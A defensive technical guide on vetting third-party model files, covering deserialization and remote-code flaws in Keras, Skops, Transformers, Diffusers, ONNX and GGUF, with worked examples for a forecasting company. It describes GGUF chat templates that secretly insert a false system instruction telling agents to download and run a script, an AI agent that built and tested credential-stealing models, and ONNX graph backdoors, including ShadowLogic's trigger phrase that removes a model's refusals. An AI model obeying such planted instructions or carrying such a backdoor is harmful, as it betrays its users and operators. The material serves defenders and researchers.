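- **Naming an outside function as a layer (CVE-2025-1550).** Keras checked only that the name in the JSON referred to a function. It did not check that the function belonged to Keras, so loading the model could call a function that runs commands. Version 3.9 limited imports to a short list of trusted modules.
- **Misusing Keras's own functions (CVE-2025-9906).** A Lambda layer could still refer to functions inside those trusted modules. One of them turned safe mode off, after which the file could load a second model without protection. The fix requires an imported object to be of a kind that Keras saves, and blocks several internal functions by name.
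- **Using the older file format (CVE-2025-9905).** When a user loaded an `.h5` file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning. Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files too.

When the researchers reported the `.h5` problem, Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to fix it and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," it wrote. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw themselves. An operator can reasonably install the fixes and still treat every outside Keras model as untrusted code.

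Skops instead lists the unfamiliar types in a file and loads it only if the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues found that the list could be wrong. In one flaw (CVE-2025-54413), Skops checked the type named in the file, but a separate, unchecked field determined which part of the object to use. In another (CVE-2025-54412), it checked a module name that it then ignored. Both are check-to-use gaps inside a single program, where the user approves something harmless and the loader uses something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed them. Even in the fixed version, an agent that approves types automatically would add little protection, since the design depends on someone knowing whether an unfamiliar type is dangerous.

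These results weaken the common advice to choose a data format over a code format. JSON is harmless if the loader only turns it into text, numbers and lists. If the loader also looks up any functions named in the JSON, the file can do much of what a pickle can, and its safety depends on how well the loader checks those names.

### What developers believed about "safe" options

Digregorio and colleagues asked practitioners how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that differed only in these settings. They did not mention that the survey was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 respondents who had experience sharing or loading models.

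| | Keras, safe mode off | Keras, safe mode on | PyTorch, `weights_only` off | PyTorch, `weights_only` on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort (out of 10) | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried about code execution | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Respondents were right to prefer the protected options, but they seem to have overestimated the protection. Keras's setting reassured them more than PyTorch's did, although Google's team had said that Keras's setting was not a security boundary. The names may explain part of this, since "safe mode" suggests safety, while "weights only" describes what the file should contain. But respondents also read in the PyTorch question that they would have to get the model's code separately, and some may reasonably have rated the option lower for that reason.

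Almost half of the respondents did not mention code execution as a worry even for PyTorch with the protection off, which is an ordinary pickle load. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with built-in security scanners. The sample is small and came through social media and personal contacts, so these results may not hold for developers generally. They do suggest that an intake team should not count on its engineers to notice a dangerous loading call in a code review.

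### Saved agent state, caches and messages between servers

Agent systems also deserialize data that people don't usually think of as an upload. A long task may have to pause until a person approves a step, so the framework saves the agent's state (its messages, tool results and variables) in a database and reloads it later. Caches similarly store results that take a lot of time or computation to produce. An inference server, which runs a large model for many users, may split the work among several processes that send serialized objects to one another.

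Pickle is a tempting choice for all of these because it can handle almost any Python object. Python's documentation suggests that a programmer might store a pickle in a database or send it across a network. An older Python page on pickle's security advises against unpickling text of doubtful origin, "for example, strings read from a socket", meaning data received over a network.

The danger in each case depends on who can write the serialized data. If a framework saves agent state as pickles in a database, anyone who can change the database can run code in every worker that resumes a task from it. Suppose the forecasting company's evaluator and orchestrator keep their state in the same database. An attacker who has taken over the evaluator could put a malicious pickle in the orchestrator's saved state, and its code would run when the orchestrator loaded it, however well the orchestrator resists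 prompt injection.

Security researchers reported in 2025 that several inference servers unpickled messages arriving over network sockets. If such a socket accepts connections from outside the group of servers, a stranger can run code on a machine with expensive hardware and access to users' prompts. The operator should block those connections and, where the software allows it, replace pickle with a format that carries only data.

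Saving state as JSON removes the pickle risk but can bring back the Keras risk. Agent state contains objects such as messages and tool calls, so a framework may add a marker to its JSON that means "rebuild an object of this class here". The loader then has to restrict which classes the marker can name. The framework also has to distinguish its own markers from identical text in a web page or tool result that the agent saved. Otherwise, an outsider could plant such text and have an object built without access to the database. Operators of LangGraph and langchain-core, two popular libraries for building agents, should compare their installed versions with the maintainers' advisories for CVE-2025-64439, which concerns the loading of saved state in LangGraph, and CVE-2025-68664, which concerns serialization in langchain-core.

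Python's documentation suggests signing pickles with HMAC, a short code computed from the data and a secret key, to detect tampering. This is useful when an attacker can reach the database but not the workers. It helps much less if all the workers share a key, because an attacker who controls one worker can sign a malicious pickle that the others will accept. Separate keys help only if each recipient also limits which senders it will load from. Using a plain data format instead of pickle avoids the problem.

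Saved state also complicates recovery from an intrusion. Matsuoka warns that restoring an agent system from backup can bring back a dormant attack. If a team rebuilds its workers but keeps the old state database, the workers may load the attacker's pickle again when they resume their first task.

### Denylists, allowlists and formats that cannot call functions

Most model scanners use a denylist, which is a list of functions that a pickle must not call. They read the opcodes without running them and raise an alarm if a listed name appears. PyTorch's restricted loader uses an allowlist, which is a list of functions that a pickle may call, and rejects everything else. It rejects so many harmless models because a single list has to serve every library.

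Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to write a separate allowlist for each library. It starts from the model class that the user expects and analyses the library's source code, without running it, to find the types of object that class can contain. It repeats this for each of those types until it finds no new ones. This produces a list of names that a pickle may import and a shorter list of functions that it may call. PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces both lists.

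Python source code does not always show what type of object a variable will hold, so these lists sometimes omit something harmless. When a pickle imports an unlisted name, PickleBall therefore substitutes an empty stand-in object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it contains an unlisted object that isn't needed for predictions, such as a record of its training settings.

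The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. ModelScan reads the file and checks its contents against a denylist. ModelTracer loads the file and checks its behaviour against a denylist.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Benign models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Denylist, applied while the file loads | 44 of 84 (52.4%) | 252 of 252 (100%) |
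| ModelScan | Denylist, applied before loading | 75 of 84 (89.3%) | 236 of 252 (93.7%) |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | One allowlist for all libraries | 84 of 84 (100%) | 157 of 252 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 of 84 (100%) | 201 of 252 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader came entirely from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. PyTorch's loader rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall loaded 46, including 17 of 18 from flair but only 15 of 51 from the newer YOLO. On the other twelve libraries, PyTorch's loader accepted every model and PickleBall failed on two because they loaded another pickle while making a prediction. A company that takes models from only a few libraries should therefore test its own, since its success rate may be far from PickleBall's overall 79.8%.

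The perfect scores against malicious models should also be read with some caution. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 files on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. None was designed to defeat an allowlist. Even if future attacks resemble these files, a tool that misses 3.5% of them would have about a one in twenty chance of stopping all 84 in the test.

An attacker who knew about PickleBall would try to cause harm using only the functions it permits, and its lists leave some room for that. For most of the libraries, PickleBall allowed a pickle to call about 61 functions, although the benign models called only two. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out. The Keras flaw that switched off safe mode worked in much the same way, through the misuse of functions the loader trusted.

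The denylist is still the weakest of these defences. Its author has to anticipate every dangerous function in Python and in every library that might be installed, including functions that are harmless alone but can load or call something else. An attacker needs only one function that the author missed, and can often test a file against the scanner before uploading it. In five of ModelScan's nine misses, the attack used functions that were not on its list, and in three it used an ordinary library function to load further malicious content. A gap in a denylist lets a malicious model load, probably unnoticed, whereas a gap in an allowlist usually stops a legitimate model from loading, which someone notices.

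A scanner also has to find the pickle before it can apply any list. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a newer scanner, cites earlier research showing that scanners and machine-learning frameworks can look for pickles in different places within a packaged model, so the framework may load one that the scanner never read. The restricted loaders avoid this problem because the same program reads the file and enforces the list. *DITTO* left ModelTracer out of its comparison as unsafe to run locally, since ModelTracer has to load a suspect file to judge it.

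Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, lists a pickle's opcodes without executing them, according to LWN. It is useful for finding out why a loader refused a model. Kellas and colleagues had to read both a flagged flair model's operations and the flair library's source code to confirm that the model was harmless. That is too much work to repeat for every upload.

The strongest of the three defences is a format that cannot express a function call. With safetensors, or with JSON that the loader converts only into basic values, nobody has to keep a list of functions complete. The loader can still contain bugs, and the weights can still hide a backdoor, but a file that follows the format cannot specify a command to run. The drawback is that the operator must supply the model's code from a trusted source.

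The forecasting company could require submissions to use such a format. If it has to accept pickles, it should load them with an up-to-date restricted loader in an isolated process without credentials, save the weights as safetensors, and delete the originals. Converting a pickle requires the same isolation as evaluating the model, because the converter usually has to load the pickle first.

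## Loading model repositories that contain code

Developers usually share a model as a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. It typically holds the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and files for the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers for the model to process. Some repositories also hold Python files, called remote code, which a library may download and run when it loads the model. Loading a repository can therefore run an attacker's code even if the weights are in a safe format such as safetensors.

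### What happens when a library loads a model by name

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, loads a model through a function called `from_pretrained`, which takes a name such as `author/model`. In outline, the library then does the following:

1. It finds the newest commit in the repository. A commit is a saved version of all the files, with a hash that identifies it.
2. It downloads `config.json` and works out which Python class it needs to build the model. For a familiar architecture, the file contains a label such as `llama`, and the library uses its own class.
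3. If the file contains an entry called `auto_map`, the entry can instead give the name of a class and of the Python file in the repository that defines it. The library checks whether the caller has allowed remote code, and stops with an error if not.
4. If the caller has allowed it, the library downloads the Python file and imports it.
5. It builds the model and loads the weights.

Importing a Python file runs the statements in it, so an attacker's code runs at step 4, before the library has read any weights. Scanning the weights would miss this code because it is in the Python file.

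### The trust_remote_code setting

The caller allows remote code by setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which is `False` by default. The setting doesn't inspect the code or limit what it can do. Once imported, the code has the same permissions as the program that loaded the model.

The setting exists because a configuration file can describe only operations that the library already has. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that older neural networks used standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. A new architecture may need something else, such as a new way to represent the order of words. Its developers then have to publish Python code along with the weights, or every user would have to write that code themselves. Reputable repositories also contain such code. DeepSeek-R1's,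 for example, includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration class.

When Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, refuses to load a repository, its error message advises the caller to inspect the code and then pass `trust_remote_code=True`. An agent could change the setting without inspecting the code, as it could with PyTorch's `weights_only`.

### How many models need custom code

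Siddiq and colleagues searched five hosting platforms for repositories with custom loading code. They counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file whose name loaders look for, such as `hubconf.py` or `modeling_*.py`. They included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. They also compared the platforms' safeguards as of October 2025.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Checks on uploads |
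|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automated scanning |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Review by maintainers |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | None documented |

The percentages are estimates of how many models need custom code. They may be too high, because a repository can contain a matching file that no loader uses. They may also be too low, because authors can omit the tag and give their code another name, such as `pipeline.py` in Diffusers. Still, a company that refuses remote code would probably keep access to the great majority of models on Hugging Face. It would lose a larger share of the models with very new architectures, which libraries haven't had time to add.

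The researchers next identified the Python files that could run during loading, 67,009 of 128,487, and checked them with several code-analysis tools. Bandit, which looks for insecure programming habits, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings there were about `assert`, a common and mostly harmless Python statement. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, matched 7% of those repositories, and most of its matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. These results show that much of the code is careless, but not how much is malicious.

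Siddiq and colleagues also ran four malware and model scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly examine serialized model files, such as pickles, so a "safe" label from one of them gives an intake team little evidence about the Python files in the same repository. None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code while a model loads.

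### What developers misunderstand

The same study examined about 600 online discussions of `trust_remote_code` and PyTorch Hub's equivalent, `trust_repo`. Many users thought the setting only let the library read metadata. Others confused it with the revision, the version of the repository to load, and believed that setting one also set the other. Some assumed the setting worked the same way for every model and framework.

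The second mistake is to treat `trust_remote_code=True` as approval of only the code that was reviewed. The setting approves whatever version the library downloads, now or later, so a developer who reads the Python files and decides they are harmless could still run code they have never read.

The study can't show how common these beliefs are, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong. Many posts were about ordinary failures, such as a higher-level function that didn't pass the setting on to the loader. Some developers avoided the setting by editing model files or the library itself, and some model leaderboards forbid it.

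### Transformers: a configuration field that led to code

In 2026, researchers found several ways to run remote code even with the setting disabled. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one of them, CVE-2026-4372, which resulted from two features that each seemed reasonable on their own.

The first feature was that Transformers copied nearly every field in `config.json` into an internal settings object, including fields that only the library was supposed to set. One of these fields controlled which version of the attention calculation the model would use. Attention relates each part of a model's input to the others, and different versions of the calculation suit different hardware.

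The second feature let users download faster versions from Hugging Face. If the attention field contained text in the form `owner/repository`, the library fetched a Python package from that repository and imported it. This part of the library never checked `trust_remote_code`.

An attacker could therefore publish an ordinary-looking model with no Python files, add one field to its configuration, and keep the malicious code in a second repository. Someone who inspected only the model's repository would find no code. The developers removed the internal field when saving a configuration and cleaned a similar public field when reading one, but they didn't clean the internal field when reading.

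According to Pluto, versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x are vulnerable, but only where the optional `kernels` package is installed. GitLab's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-4372*, lists every version before 5.3.0. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, blocks the internal field and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for packages from outside Hugging Face's own kernels collection. Pluto criticises the field block for being a denylist and would prefer an allowlist.

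Users downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times while the flaw was open, but this figure greatly overstates the exposure. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads from PyPI over the same period, though that count leaves out container images with the package already installed. Pluto demonstrated the attack but did not report any real-world use of it.

Many operators could not have known they needed to update. The release notes listed a security fix among routine changes, without a CVE number or severity, and the public record of the flaw appeared 81 days after the fix.

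Version 5.3.0 is also no longer enough. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers loaded LightGlue, an image-matching model. The library used the `trust_remote_code` value from the model's own configuration instead of the caller's, so the submitter could in effect approve their own code. Every version before 5.5.0 has this flaw, so an intake service needs 5.5.0 or later.

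### Diffusers: a check in the wrong place

A Diffusers model usually consists of several components, such as a tokenizer and an image decoder. A class called a pipeline runs them in order. Most models use a pipeline from the Diffusers library, but a repository can supply its own in a Python file.

*FaceHugger*, a report by Zaban and Shani (2026) for the security company Zafran, traces how Diffusers loaded these files. A function called `download` fetched the configuration, checked whether the repository required custom code, and then fetched everything else. Later code read the configuration again from the disk, chose a pipeline file, and imported it. This later code did not repeat the check, so an attacker only had to make the two readings give different results about whether custom code would run.

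| Flaw | What the check examined | What the loader could import |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | Whether the load called for a custom pipeline | A file named `None.py` |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration as it stood at the first request | Code added before the second request |
| CVE-2026-44513, two repositories | The file list of the model's repository | A pipeline from the other repository |
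| CVE-2026-44513, local model with an online pipeline | Nothing | The online pipeline |
| CVE-2026-44513, local model with custom components | Nothing | Python files in the local folder |

The file name `None.py` comes from a small programming mistake. Python uses `None` to mean that the caller has not supplied something. When the caller gave no pipeline name, the loader turned `None` into text, added `.py`, and looked for a file with that name. The check correctly treated `None` as meaning that there was no custom code.

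CVE-2026-45804 is a race condition. Unless the caller specified a revision, `download` looked up the newest commit twice, once for the configuration and again for the remaining files. An attacker could publish a harmless configuration and replace it between the two lookups. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in local tests, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42205*, a database entry on the same flaw, gives about 0.5 seconds.

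An attacker is unlikely to hit such a short gap for a particular user, but could repeat the switch on a popular repository until it worked on someone. If a repository has 10,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, then on average 10,000 ÷ 86,400 × 0.3 ≈ 0.035 of them are in the gap at any moment, so the attacker would need about 29 switches to reach one user. The attack doesn't work on someone who already has all the files in a local cache, because the library then skips the second request.

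The local-folder flaws matter most for an intake service because downloading a repository, inspecting it, and then loading the local copy is normally the careful approach. In Diffusers, loading a local copy bypassed the check because it never called `download`. A service that had inspected only the weights could have run a Python file from a component folder, even with `trust_remote_code` off.

Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, fixed all three CVEs, and earlier versions should be treated as vulnerable. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains that the developers moved the check into the function that every custom Python file must pass through before import. The check now applies to local files, files from another repository, and files that arrived after the first request.

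### The check-to-use gap

All of these flaws are check-to-use gaps, because the library imported something other than what it had checked. The same problem appeared earlier in ZIP readers that got different contents from the same archive. Zaban and Shani use the security term "time of check to time of use" for the whole Diffusers group, although only CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing. The others could occur even if the files never changed, because the check either examined the wrong thing or never ran.

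Moving the check to the point of import solves much of the problem. The program then checks the file it is about to run, and a programmer who adds a new way to load models can't easily forget the check. Both Hugging Face fixes do this to some extent. The Diffusers fix covers every custom module, and the fix for CVE-2026-4372 adds the missing permission check to the kernel loader.

But a check at import can't detect whether the code has changed since someone reviewed it. Zaban and Shani found this problem in Transformers as well. The library normally saves the commit's hash from its first request and uses it for later ones, but some loading functions didn't pass it on when fetching Python code. A user who had approved a repository's code could therefore receive a newer, malicious version. The library printed a warning but still ran the code.

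The remedy is to pin the revision by giving the loader the full hash of one commit. A branch name such as `main` does not pin the revision, because the repository's owner can point the branch to new files at any time. A pin also covers only one repository, so it would not have locked the contents of the second repository in CVE-2026-4372. Transformers has a separate setting for the code's revision, `code_revision`, and a caller who allows remote code should set both.

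In a multi-agent system, the gap can be far longer than 0.3 seconds. Suppose the forecasting company lets submitters name a repository instead of uploading files. The intake agent downloads `author/model` in the morning, scans it, and reports that it is safe. The evaluator loads `author/model` in the afternoon. The submitter has several hours in between to replace the files, and can do so without exploiting a software flaw. The intake agent should pass on the commit's hash or, better, the files it scanned.

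### An agent that published malicious models

Attackers have begun to automate the work of creating such repositories. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which a new Hugging Face account published on 24 November 2026. The security company JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was running in ARTEX, a tool for automated attacks. Ofonagoro's *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026) reports that criminals have also used ARTEX to steal signing certificates. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

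The fake model used `auto_map` to make the loader import the attacker's Python files, so the attack worked on anyone who had set `trust_remote_code=True`. The model also included the same code in two pickle files, which PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked. Once running, the code collected passwords and keys from its environment and saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

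The agent was the code's first victim. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it, apparently as a test, and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog could tell from this mistake what had made the model.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new user name. It contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. That fits what Siddiq and colleagues found about scanners, since the repository had no pickle file to scan. The code searched for settings that suggest the attacker was targeting a specific model-serving platform.

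Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case provides little evidence of how well such attacks work, but it shows how quickly one account could try variations. Nine of the repositories contained malformed files for testing how a tokenizer loader would react.

Many companies allow their servers to contact Hugging Face and block most other sites, but this would not have stopped the theft because the stolen data went to Hugging Face. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an earlier malicious package that sent stolen data to private Hugging Face datasets. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from the site while blocking requests that write to it.

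### A loading procedure

An intake service can close most of these gaps by downloading and loading each repository in separate steps. It should use Transformers 5.5.0 or later and Diffusers 0.38.0 or later, and handle each repository as follows.

1. **Pin a commit.** Look up the full hash once and record it. Download that version as plain files, without calling `from_pretrained`, and use only this copy from then on.
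2. **List every Python file and every reference to code.** Search all the folders, including those for individual components. In the configuration files, look for `auto_map`, custom pipelines, the names of other repositories, and unexpected fields that begin with an underscore. A model with no Python files may still have a reference that leads to some.
3. **Refuse remote code by default.** Fix `trust_remote_code=False` in the same locked loading tool as `weights_only=True`. If the company really needs the model, a person should read the code first. Many repositories are adapted from a few well-known models, so the reviewer can skip a file whose digest matches one that the company has already approved.
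4. **Copy the reviewed files to an internal store.** Leave out any Python that the model doesn't need, record a digest for each remaining file, and make the store read-only for the agents that load models. The evaluator should receive a location in this store, never a public repository name.
5. **Load without network access.** Use an isolated process that holds no credentials. If the model tries to fetch code from a second repository, as in CVE-2026-4372, the load fails and the service learns about the hidden reference. This does not stop malicious Python that is already in the folder, which is why the search in step 2 has to come first.

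## Checking ONNX, GGUF and safetensors model files

Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF are the usual alternatives to pickle for sharing a model. None of them contains pickled Python, so a correct loader can read these files without calling any function the sender chose. The formats differ in what they hold besides the weights, and the remaining attacks depend on those other contents.

### What each format holds

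A safetensors file has three parts: eight bytes that give the length of a header, the header, and raw numbers. The header is JSON text that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor. The file doesn't describe how to calculate with the numbers, so the model's structure has to come from a library or separate code.

An ONNX file also describes the calculation, as a graph in which each node is an operator, such as "multiply these matrices" or "compare these values", and the links carry results from one node to the next. The program that runs the file, usually ONNX Runtime, supplies its own code for every standard operator. The encoding limits a single file to 2 GB, so large models keep their weights in additional files, and the main file lists where to find them.

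GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that GGUF puts in one file what a safetensors repository spreads over several. The file starts with a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table of tensors and then the weights. The metadata names the model's architecture, and llama.cpp builds the calculation for that architecture from its own code. The metadata usually also includes a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads.

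| | safetensors | ONNX | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In the file | In the file or in additional files | In the file |
| Structure of the calculation | Separate code | In the file, as a graph | The loader's own code |
| Chat template | Separate file | Separate file | In the file |

An ONNX model can also name a custom operator, one that the standard doesn't define. The file holds only the operator's name and settings. The operator's code is in a native library (compiled machine code), which someone has to install and register before the model will load. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note that extensions to ONNX Runtime can come from PyPI and run with the user's permissions. An intake service should reject a model that needs an unfamiliar operator, because an agent that installs the missing library has run the submitter's program.

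### Errors in the program that reads the file

File readers written in C or C++ can have memory errors. If a reader uses a length given in the file without checking it, it may write past the memory it set aside, and an attacker can sometimes use that to run code. CVE-2025-53630 was a flaw of this kind in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. A size calculation could overflow, meaning the result was too large for its variable and wrapped round to a small number. The reader could then read and write outside its allocated memory.

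Python readers mostly avoid memory errors, but a malicious file can still make them hang. An unconfirmed user report on Hugging Face describes a 44-byte GGUF file that hangs llama.cpp's Python reader. The file's header declares 100 million metadata entries, and the reader tries to read them all. Each entry needs at least 13 bytes (eight for the length of its name, four for its type and one for its value), so 100 million entries would take up at least 1.3 GB. A reader could reject the file immediately by comparing the count with the file's size.

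In a similar report on Hugging Face, also unconfirmed, an impossible list length occupied a pool of workers until another program stopped them. ModelScan did not support the format, so it could not scan the file. An intake service should check every count and length against the number of bytes left in the file, and isolate the code that reads these files as it does its other parsers.

### ONNX weights outside the model's folder

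For each tensor stored in a separate file, an ONNX model gives a path and, optionally, a starting position and a length. A loader that doesn't check the path will open whatever file it points to. If the path leads outside the model's folder to a file of passwords, the loader reads that file's bytes as weights. The attacker also designed the model's graph, which can copy those weights to the output without running any of the attacker's own code. The service then returns the passwords with its predictions, or includes them in the model if it saves the model again as a single file.

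The ONNX project has had to fix its path check more than once. CVE-2022-25882 let a model read files outside its folder. CVE-2024-27318 bypassed the fix and affected the `onnx` Python package up to version 1.15.0. CVE-2025-51480 was the same weakness in the function that saves external data, where a crafted path could overwrite a file. Teams should compare their installed version with the project's current advisories, since the check may fail again.

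A simpler defence is to refuse external data. A model that forecasts electricity demand is unlikely to approach 2 GB, so the forecasting company can require a single file. A service that needs larger models should accept only plain file names, without folders or links. It also has to record a digest for each additional file, because the main ONNX file's digest doesn't cover weights stored in other files.

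### Chat templates that run code

Chat templates are written in Jinja, a templating language also used for web pages. Whether a template can run an attacker's code depends on the program that evaluates it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that C++ programs such as llama.cpp use a restricted engine that doesn't run on Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system don't work there.

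Python programs usually evaluate templates with the Jinja2 library, which has an ordinary mode and a sandboxed one. In ordinary mode, a template can reach Python's internal objects and use them to run commands. The package llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, evaluated templates in ordinary mode until version 0.2.72 fixed the problem (CVE-2024-34359). Hugging Face created a repository to analyse the exploit in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

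Such templates exist in public repositories. The developer of Canary, a tool for checking templates, reports that 20 of more than 130,000 templates would run code in a vulnerable loader. The developer has an interest in the result, and some of the 20 may be researchers' demonstrations. An operator can remove this risk without deciding which templates are malicious, by evaluating all of them in Jinja2's sandboxed mode or in a C++ engine.

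### Chat templates that change the conversation

A sandboxed template still writes the model's input, so a malicious one can add a sentence that the user never sees and that the model may treat as an instruction from the operator. In July 2025, Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated this with GGUF files. A repository's web page could display a clean template while the file that users downloaded contained a different one, so a reviewer has to read the template from the file itself. Pillar Security (2025) reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, but neither classed it as a vulnerability in its platform.

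The five malicious repositories described earlier used templates of this kind in real attacks. Düzgün, who reported them for the open-source security project Malspark, found them on 26 November 2026 by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Their GGUF models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that about 226,000 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the scan found roughly one malicious repository per 45,000 with GGUF files. The true rate could be higher because the scan could not detect some threats, such as a backdoor in the weights.

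Düzgün's title counts the downloads as victims, but one person can download a file several times, and nobody knows how many infections followed.

Two of the models, from an account named Mir2k, had a Windows program appended to them and a template that made the model print the command to start it. Loaders ignored the program because they read only the parts of a file that the file's tables point to. Neither part did any harm on its own, because the program couldn't start itself and the template contained no malware.

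The attacker also added the hidden program and the instruction to start it at different times. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the models went online on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, and the attacker replaced the templates on 26 November. A reviewer who approved the template on the first day would have been correct at the time. Anyone who had pinned that version would have kept the hidden program but never received the instruction to start it.

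ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus products and pickle scanners raised no alarm on the live files. One reason may be size, since KIberblick cites Hugging Face's documentation as saying that the site scans only files under 2 GB. An intake service doesn't need to recognise the hidden program, however. It can calculate how much unexplained data follows the weights:

extra bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the farthest tensor, counted from that start)

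The result should be zero or a few bytes of padding. For the Mir2k model that carried its program uncompressed, it was about 12 MB. The safetensors loader runs an equivalent check itself and rejects any file that its tensors don't fill exactly.

The other three models, from an account named timdedid, targeted agents. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with a PowerShell (Windows' command language) tool to download and run a script. Almost any test conversation would have triggered this, but a tester watching the chat window would not have seen the added text. The attack would still have worked only if a small model obeyed the instruction and its harness let it run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script.

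Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. On 29 November, KIberblick found that Ollama, another site that distributes models, still had a copy of one timdedid model under a different name but with the same digest. A blocklist should therefore contain digests as well as repository names.

According to its PyPI page, *c4nary* reads a template's instructions, including branches that depend on what the user typed, without running them. *ggufdoctor*, its page says, runs the template on a fixed set of conversations and compares the output with that of the original model's template. Running the template would expose an addition like Mir2k's, which appears in every conversation, but could miss one triggered by a phrase that isn't in the fixed set.

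Replacing the file's template is safer than judging whether it is safe, and ThreatRoundup recommends giving the runtime a reviewed template instead. For an adapted version of a well-known model, the operator can usually get the template from the original developer. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra data while leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised running it in isolation.

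### Backdoors in an ONNX graph

An attacker who edits an ONNX graph can change the model's answers without retraining it. The simplest version adds a few standard operators at the end:

out = (1 − t(x)) · f(x) + t(x) · c

Here x is the input, f(x) is the honest model's answer, and c is the answer the attacker wants. t(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the honest forecast is 31,000 megawatts and the attacker wants 20,000.

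- Without the trigger: (1 − 0) · 31,000 + 0 · 20,000 = 31,000
- With the trigger: (1 − 1) · 31,000 + 1 · 20,000 = 20,000

The attacker can build t(x) from ordinary comparisons, for example by checking for an unusual combination of temperature readings. The file remains valid ONNX, so a malware scanner finds nothing.

Accuracy tests are also unlikely to find it. If a test input contains the trigger with probability one in a million, the chance that 10,000 independent inputs all lack it is

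(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

The company would need about three million test inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The company might still miss a single hit, because an error of 11,000 megawatts in one of 10,000 forecasts raises the average error by only 1.1 megawatts. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in real data, so that ordinary testing will never find it.

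Inspecting the graph is more promising, since the added operators must be in it. In a small forecasting model, a reviewer can trace every path from input to output and ask what each comparison is for. A large language model has too many operators for this, and many legitimate ones also make comparisons. The forecasting company could avoid the problem by choosing the architecture itself and accepting only the weights as safetensors. The submitter would then have no graph to alter, but this approach would exclude models with unusual designs.

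### ShadowLogic

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) put a backdoor of this kind into two language models in ONNX format. The backdoor changes the numbers inside the model, rather than substituting a fixed answer, so that the model stops refusing harmful requests when the user includes a secret phrase.

To find the right change, the researchers recorded the model's internal values on 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones that it refused. They averaged the values for each group and used the difference as the direction that separates a normal answer from a refusal. The added part of the graph checks for the secret phrase and, if it is present, adjusts the model's internal values using this direction, without changing the original weights.

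| Model | Harmful requests answered, original | Harmful requests answered, with the backdoor and phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 62% |
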